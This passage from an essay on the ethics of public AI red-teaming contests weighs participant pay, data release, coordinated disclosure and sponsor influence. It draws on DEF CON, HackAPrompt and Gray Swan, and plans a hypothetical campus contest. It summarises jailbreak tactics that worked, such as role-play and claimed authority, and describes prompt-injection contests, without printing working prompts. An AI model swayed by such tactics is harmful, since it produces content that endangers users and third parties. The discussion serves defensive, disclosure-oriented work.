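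Failed attempts are also useful to the organiser. Only 4 per cent of the SaTML chats succeeded, but the dataset includes the other 96 per cent, which researchers can use to learn what doesn't work. A contest that rewards only successes therefore gets most of its data without paying for it.

Huntr's terms state that contributors are neither employees nor contractors and that Huntr pays prizes at its own discretion. Such terms don't always settle someone's legal status, which in many countries depends on how much control the company has over the work. Participants who log in when they like would have trouble claiming to be employees, while those who work fixed hours on assigned tasks would have a better case.

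Organisers reply that participants get access, skills, prizes and recognition in return. AI Village points out that people at DEF CON 31 could test leading models without breaking the companies' terms, and says it is part of the hacker ethic to let users test the technology they are exposed to. The SaTML organisers gave each team $20 in credits to use the models, and the best three attacks and defences won cash and a travel grant. Kahn reports that the relaunched Arena has beginners' challenges between the big competitions.

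By June 2025, Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors, several full-time employees and some interns from the Arena (Gray Swan, 2025). Even if that came to 20 people, it would be about one in 750 of a community that reached roughly 15,000, although many members may never have wanted a job. The chance of being hired is a benefit for the best contestants, but for the rest it is a poor substitute for pay.

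The organisers' reply seems right for a single conference session. Most people who spend 50 minutes on a puzzle don't think of it as employment, and they learn something. The reply is weaker for people who compete every week, because they have already had most of the educational benefit and their work is becoming more valuable to the company. Gray Swan's head told Kahn that the Arena's community would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people engaged. He was talking about how technical the attacks had become, but some contestants may also have decided that the rewards no longer justified the effort.

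An organiser that sells the results, or passes them to a company that will use them commercially, should pay all participants for their time and treat prizes as an extra. It should also publish how many hours participants worked and what share of participants earned anything. An organiser that runs a free public event and publishes the findings has less need to pay.

### Whether contest data should be open

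Some jailbreakers would rather have the data than more money. Latent Space's podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025) covers complaints about Anthropic's 2025 contest from Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker. After running into a fault in the contest's interface, he called for the company to open-source the data it had collected. He helps lead a group of hackers who favour "radical transparency" and think sharing attacks helps everyone build safer systems.

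Openness would partly answer the complaint about labour, because contestants could learn from one another and small developers could use attacks that they couldn't afford to commission. The SaTML organisers released their data for much the same reason. For its own tests, Gray Swan publishes charts and the data behind them under an open licence but keeps the test questions private, because a model trained on them might score well without being any safer.

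Privacy is another reason for limits, since an open dataset can't be recalled. Contestants may also disagree about publication. One who wants everything published can release their own prompts if the rules allow it, but can't give permission for other contestants. Open release is a good default for successful prompts from mild challenges if their writers agree and someone has checked them for personal details. Transcripts about self-harm or abuse are better shared only with researchers who register and promise to delete material on request.

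### Data terms for Ashby

The GDPR probably doesn't apply to Ashby, because the contest takes place on an American campus and recruits there. A participant's European passport makes no difference. The organisers decide to offer similar rights anyway. The university also gives up any claim that its own policies might give it to work done on its laptops. The draft terms are:

1. Participants keep any copyright in what they write. The university and the three companies claim none in the prompts or the outputs.
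2. The university may study the conversations. The companies may use them, without names, to test and repair their chatbots, which includes training them to refuse similar requests. They may not sell or publish the conversations, use them in advertising or try to identify anyone.
3. The organisers may publish a successful submission only if its writer is an adult and has agreed. They will send the writer the exact text first, and the writer can refuse until 30 days after the event.
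4. Each published conversation will have its own random number. The organisers will remove personal details about the participant and anyone else, and will name winners only if they wish, never beside their transcripts.
5. Participants can ask for a copy of their prompts and of any other information about them. The organisers will reply within 30 days and may leave out dangerous or illegal outputs.
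6. Anyone whom a conversation describes may ask for its removal at any time, whether or not they took part. The organisers will delete their own copy and ask the companies and registered users to do the same, but can't promise that every copy will disappear.
7. The organisers will destroy the list that matches people to conversations after 90 days. After that, a participant who wants something removed will have to describe it.

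If graders and software accept 42 per cent of the 900 submissions, about 378 could be publishable. Graders will mark personal details as they read the hate speech and self-harm submissions. Software grades the other two challenges, so somebody must read up to 189 more transcripts for personal details, which should take about 16 hours at five minutes each. For the private data challenge, the reader will need the list of planted records to tell an invented patient from a real one. The organisers won't publish anything by the 16- and 17-year-olds, partly because American law often lets minors cancel a contract.

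Participants will log in with a random code from a card. Their contact details, which the organisers need for the follow-up survey, will stay in a separate file.

The flat fee works out at nearly $17 an hour, counting the briefing and the break. The organisers realise they have budgeted nothing for the graders, who will do the most unpleasant work. At $25 an hour, the graders' 180 hours will cost $4,500. Each company agrees to pay the university a third of that before the event, whatever the results. The organisers send the data terms and the graders' pay to the ethics board.

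## Reporting flaws and publishing the results

Ashby's data terms would let the organisers publish up to about 378 successful conversations, many of which would also serve as instructions for attacking a chatbot. The organisers still have to decide whom to tell first, how long to wait before publishing and how much to release.

Security researchers normally use coordinated disclosure, which gives owners time to repair a flaw before anyone publishes it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) traces the practice back about 30 years and notes that it also protects people who find flaws, because following it shows good faith. If a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can help, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988. The center's *CVD Guide* concludes that the disputes that arise during disclosure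 have no single right answer.

### Why language models are a poor fit

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and scope. This definition is hard to apply because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. In their example, a report of one missed email is of little use to a spam filter's owner, but an easy method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting.

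Flaws in AI models are also harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, while a model's owner may have to retrain the model or change its stated purpose. A repair might block the reported prompt but not a reworded one. People who use a hosted chatbot often can't tell which version they are using, so they can't easily check whether anything has changed.

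If anyone can download a model, its owner can't repair the copies. Weedon (2025) raised this problem in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, when OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in two downloadable models. The company could not enforce safeguards or withdraw access later under the licence it had chosen.

One flaw may also affect several companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. Some attack strategies worked on several companies' models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. Its report, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, adds that attacks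 which worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Publishing a jailbreak once the best-defended company has fixed its model could therefore expose its competitors.

When someone reports a flaw to one developer, its competitors may not hear about it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with each other. A finder who wants to warn everyone has to fill in several forms, and those in the survey had between seven and 53 fields. The researchers built a single form that can send one report to many developers and coordinators. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends disclosure centres where companies could subscribe to reports about particular models. Either idea would save finders work, but neither can make a company act, and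 nobody has yet measured whether the new form speeds up repairs.

Some findings don't fit any of the usual reporting channels. For example, OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language, according to SecurityBrief US. An organiser should therefore agree on a named contact with each model owner before the event.

Jailbreaks are also unusually easy to reuse. Exploiting a published software flaw often takes some skill, but anyone can copy and paste a prompt. Delaying publication helps only if the owner fixes the flaw in that time.

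### DEF CON 31: six months' delay and no company names

The organisers and companies agreed that the contest would hide which company each model belonged to. They also agreed to disclose the findings six months after the conference, through a process like the one used for software vulnerabilities, according to AI Village.

In 2024 the organisers published a report and what they called a "semi-public" dataset of more than 17,000 conversations. According to OODA Loop's summary, role-play and storytelling were among the most successful tactics, and models tended to agree with users who claimed authority. Ordinary users might therefore mislead a model by accident. The models mostly matched the harmfulness of what people typed and did not escalate it.

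These are useful lessons about chatbots in general, but they don't show which company's model did worst. The companies got six months' warning, but a deadline puts little pressure on a company to fix a flaw if nobody can tell whose it is. Neither AI Village's account nor the report's summary mentions a duty to repair flaws or a later test of repairs.

Hiding the companies' names also denied participants credit. In the medical device lab that AI Village used as a model, people who found a flaw could write about it once the manufacturer had repaired it, but DEF CON 31 participants could not say whose chatbot they had broken.

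### The 2024 contest: proving a departure from the documentation

In the next year's contest, participants had to show that the model was statistically likely to depart from its model card; a single harmful output was no longer enough (CSET, 2024). A model card describes what a model should do and how well. According to this one, for example, the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

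A single offensive answer doesn't contradict that claim. Suppose a participant asks 100 suitable questions. A model that refuses 95 per cent of such questions will fail on 10 or more about 3 per cent of the time, so 10 failures would be fairly good evidence against the card. But if 200 people ran the same test on a model that met its claim, about six would see 10 or more failures by chance. Participants might also report only the model's failures. *To Err is AI* describes how the organisers recorded every prompt and output, so judges could check for this.

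Participants filed 200 reports, and the judges sent most of them back at the first stage. During the event, the judges added $50 awards for interesting single prompts. After receiving a large number of jailbreaks, they required jailbreakers to show a general failure, which paid $500. They paid out $7,400 in total.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for best single submission. He asked the model about laws that didn't exist, and it summarised them anyway. The judges told him eight prompts were too few and he needed 20. His report led to a new warning on the model card that the model may accidentally give professional advice.

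The public learned more from this contest than from DEF CON 31. Everyone knew which model was being tested, the changes to its model card are public, and AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset* contains all the raw data. But the Allen Institute for AI, which built the model, mainly had to correct the model's documentation. The easiest response to a model that invents laws is to write that nobody should rely on it for legal advice. *To Err is AI* argues that the new wording makes such harm much less likely among responsible users. This seems optimistic, since a lawyer in a hurry may never read a model card. The organisers expected later versions of the model to benefit from the jailbreak reports, but did not describe any retest.

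### Vetted bounties: everything confidential

OpenAI's private bounty for biological risks is much more secretive. Under its April 2026 terms, testers sign non-disclosure agreements that cover prompts, answers, findings and all communications.

The rules and reward amount are public, but testers can't disclose what they found. When OpenAI announced the permanent programme, it did not promise to publish results or let outsiders check repairs. The company has good reasons to repair serious flaws and may well retest them, but the public has to rely on the company's own account.

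Secrecy is easier to justify for biological weapons than for anything else in these events, but these agreements cover far more than dangerous details. Read literally, they would stop a tester from warning another company that the same jailbreak works on its model, or from revealing that OpenAI had ignored a report.

A narrower agreement could keep the prompts and answers secret indefinitely but let testers say, after a fixed period, that they had found a flaw, roughly how serious it was and whether the company had repaired it. Testers should also be free to contact other affected companies and public authorities immediately.

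### How much to release

| Release | What outsiders can check | Main drawback | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | The attacks, the outputs and the graders' decisions | Anyone can copy the attacks | Harmless targets, such as planted codes |
| Redacted transcripts | What kind of failure occurred | Readers may be able to fill in the gaps | Offensive outputs, with the working part of the prompt removed |
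| Access on request | Everything, but only for approved researchers | Somebody has to judge the applicants, and copies can leak | Self-harm, abuse and jailbreaks that still work |
| Aggregate results | How often each model failed | Outsiders can't find grading mistakes | Weapons challenges |
| Nothing | Nothing | The owner faces no public pressure | Illegal material |

Researchers usually defend full release by arguing that others must be able to reproduce their results. This argument is weaker for chatbots than for most subjects, because companies keep changing their models. Even on the original models, at least 6,000 prompts from the 2023 HackAPrompt contest worked only some of the time. Transcripts are more useful for checking whether graders judged the outputs sensibly.

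The public can hold developers accountable without seeing a working jailbreak. People need to know which model failed, at what, how often, and whether its owner fixed the flaw. The DEF CON 31 organisers released conversations without company names, so readers could copy an attack but couldn't tell which company was responsible for the flaw.

By contrast, Dziemian and colleagues named all 13 models and published attack success rates, which ranged from 0.5 per cent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they released only 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks. All 95 targeted Qwen, Alibaba's downloadable model, and none had worked on a closed model. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on downloadable ones, while British and American government institutes received all the attacks. Outsiders can ask for an evaluation against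 a larger private set of attacks.

This arrangement is better than DEF CON 31's, though outsiders have to trust Gray Swan's scoring. The ranking is also rough, because participants chose which anonymised models to attack and attacked some more than others. People who use Qwen bear most of the remaining risk, since its owner can't fix copies that others have already downloaded.

### Two opposite decisions about attack records

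Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, released about 600,000 prompts from more than 2,800 people. They told their sponsors before the contest that they would publish, but did not give companies early access. Competitors had to make a model print a harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key, so a successful attack produced nothing dangerous. The researchers also argued that jailbreaks were already easy to find online and that the data would help defenders more than attackers.

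Their argument is convincing for the outputs but less so for the prompts. Schulhoff and colleagues themselves thought the same techniques might make a model produce toxic text, and they reported discovering a new kind of attack. If the results are general enough to help defenders, some would probably help attackers too. The added risk was probably small in 2023, when jailbreaks were plentiful. Models are harder to break now, so an organiser would need a better reason to publish working jailbreaks immediately.

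In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues withheld the raw records of their simulated attacks, some of which contained usable harmful instructions. They offered the records on request to researchers and affected developers' safety teams, and promised to notify the developers of the five main target models before any release.

Sharing such material only with researchers was the right choice, but someone has to decide who counts as a researcher. Feffer and colleagues also describe their instructions, models and settings in enough detail for a competent team to generate similar attacks. This level of detail helps others reproduce the study and still prevents casual copying, but it won't stop a skilled attacker.

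### Whether released data help defenders or attackers

There is very little evidence either way, but defenders do use the data. For example, *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) uses a HackAPrompt dataset to develop software that recognises attacks. The researchers first replaced a keyword in the data with random strings, presumably so that the software couldn't simply rely on that word. Defences built on contest data can easily learn the quirks of the contest instead of the attacks.

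CAISI plans to use the Gray Swan data to improve its own security tests, and the organisers of the SaTML contest compiled *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* to encourage research on defences. These cases show that defenders want the data, but they don't show that any product became safer.

Attackers rarely publish their methods, so a lack of documented misuse is weak evidence that misuse is rare. A model owner could search its logs for attacks that resemble those in a newly released dataset and compare their frequency before and after the release. Until somebody does this, organisers can't estimate how likely misuse is and should decide whether to release a dataset mainly by how harmful its misuse would be.

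### Credit and freedom to speak

Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, nine allow public disclosure but only three allow anonymous reports. A student who finds a flaw and hopes to work in security needs to be able to describe it publicly, while someone whose employer disapproves may need to stay anonymous.

Contests can give participants more than prize money. Schulhoff and colleagues made several HackAPrompt winners co-authors of their paper. Shea-Blymyer was able to publish his own account of the 2024 contest, including how the judges treated him and how he got the model to answer a question about a biological attack. Letting participants speak freely gave the public a valuable account of the event, but it also revealed a jailbreak.

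Organisers can restrict only the working prompts and harmful outputs, asking participants to keep them private until an agreed date. Participants should be free to discuss the event, their scores and any complaints as soon as they leave. They should also be free to disclose that the model owner has missed a deadline for repairs.

### When the model owner pays

Model owners have helped judge or report on their own products at several of these events. Employees of Cohere and Google, which had both supplied models, co-wrote the DEF CON 31 report, and every partner saw it before publication. The report describes its analysis as independent. In 2024 Allen Institute staff sat on the panel that judged flaws in the institute's model, although volunteers helped participants make their case.

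Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were co-authors with Dziemian. An Anthropic model had the best result and a Google model the worst, and Google had no employee among the authors. There is no sign that this affected the figures, since participants didn't know which model they were attacking and software judged the attacks. But a reader who knew only the authors' employers could reasonably be suspicious. Sponsorship of this kind continues, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) announces that Beam is a target in a Gray Swan contest co-sponsored by its maker, Reflection AI.

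If model owners were banned from funding these events, few would take place, because the owners also provide access to the models. A ban would also spare companies a cost they ought to bear. The larger danger is that a sponsor influences an event in ways the results don't show, such as by quietly having a challenge removed. Weedon wants companies to explain which risks they chose to address and whether the findings led to real changes. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle disputes about what counts as a flaw.

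An organiser should publish the sponsorship agreement, and should collect sponsors' money before anyone knows the results. Sponsors can have a short period to point out factual errors and dangerous details, but no veto. Someone without a stake in the models should do the analysis. The report should list any challenges a sponsor refused to allow.

### Ashby's release timetable

The Ashby organisers agree on these dates with the three model owners before registration opens:

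| Time after the event | Step |
|---|---|
| Same day | The organisers warn all three owners about any jailbreak that seems likely to work on more than one model. |
| 7 days | Each owner receives the accepted submissions for its model, with the version and settings. |
| 30 days | Owners say which flaws they will try to repair. The deadline for participants to refuse publication passes. |
| 80 days | Finders choose whether the report should credit them, before the organisers destroy the list of names at 90 days. |
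| 90 days | Owners describe their repairs, and the organisers start retesting. |
| 120 days | The organisers publish the report, with or without repairs. |
| 180 days | The organisers release the approved transcripts, and participants may publish their own prompts. |

The owners' authorisation expires at the end of each shift, so the organisers obtain a second one for the retest. Software will try 20 jailbreaks from the private data and soap challenges 100 times each, with some attempts reworded. If a jailbreak fails all 100 times, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, by the rule of three. For hate speech and self-harm, paid graders will read five replies to each of 20 attacks, which should take about eight hours. Five replies per attack are enough to identify only the repairs that have plainly failed.

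The report will name the models and give the number of accepted submissions for each challenge. It will also list the flaws that the models' owners tried to repair and give the retest results. The organisers will openly release the transcripts from the private data challenge, but only registered researchers will get those involving hate speech and self-harm.

The soap transcripts are harder to classify because some of the jailbreaks may also work on weapons questions. The two companies had agreed only to report how many did. The organisers now ask them to identify which ones worked, and will publish only the jailbreaks that failed on weapons questions with both companies' models.

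One owner asks for the right to approve the report. The organisers refuse, but give all three owners 14 days to comment on a draft. An owner that is still working on a repair may delay the release of a particular jailbreak once, by up to 60 days, but can't delay the report. The organisers will disclose that each owner paid $1,500 towards the grading, and will publish any changes the owners requested, leaving out dangerous details.

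Participants may talk about the event as soon as they leave. They may warn another affected company or a public authority about a flaw at any time. The organisers add these rules to the consent form and send the form to the ethics board with the timetable.
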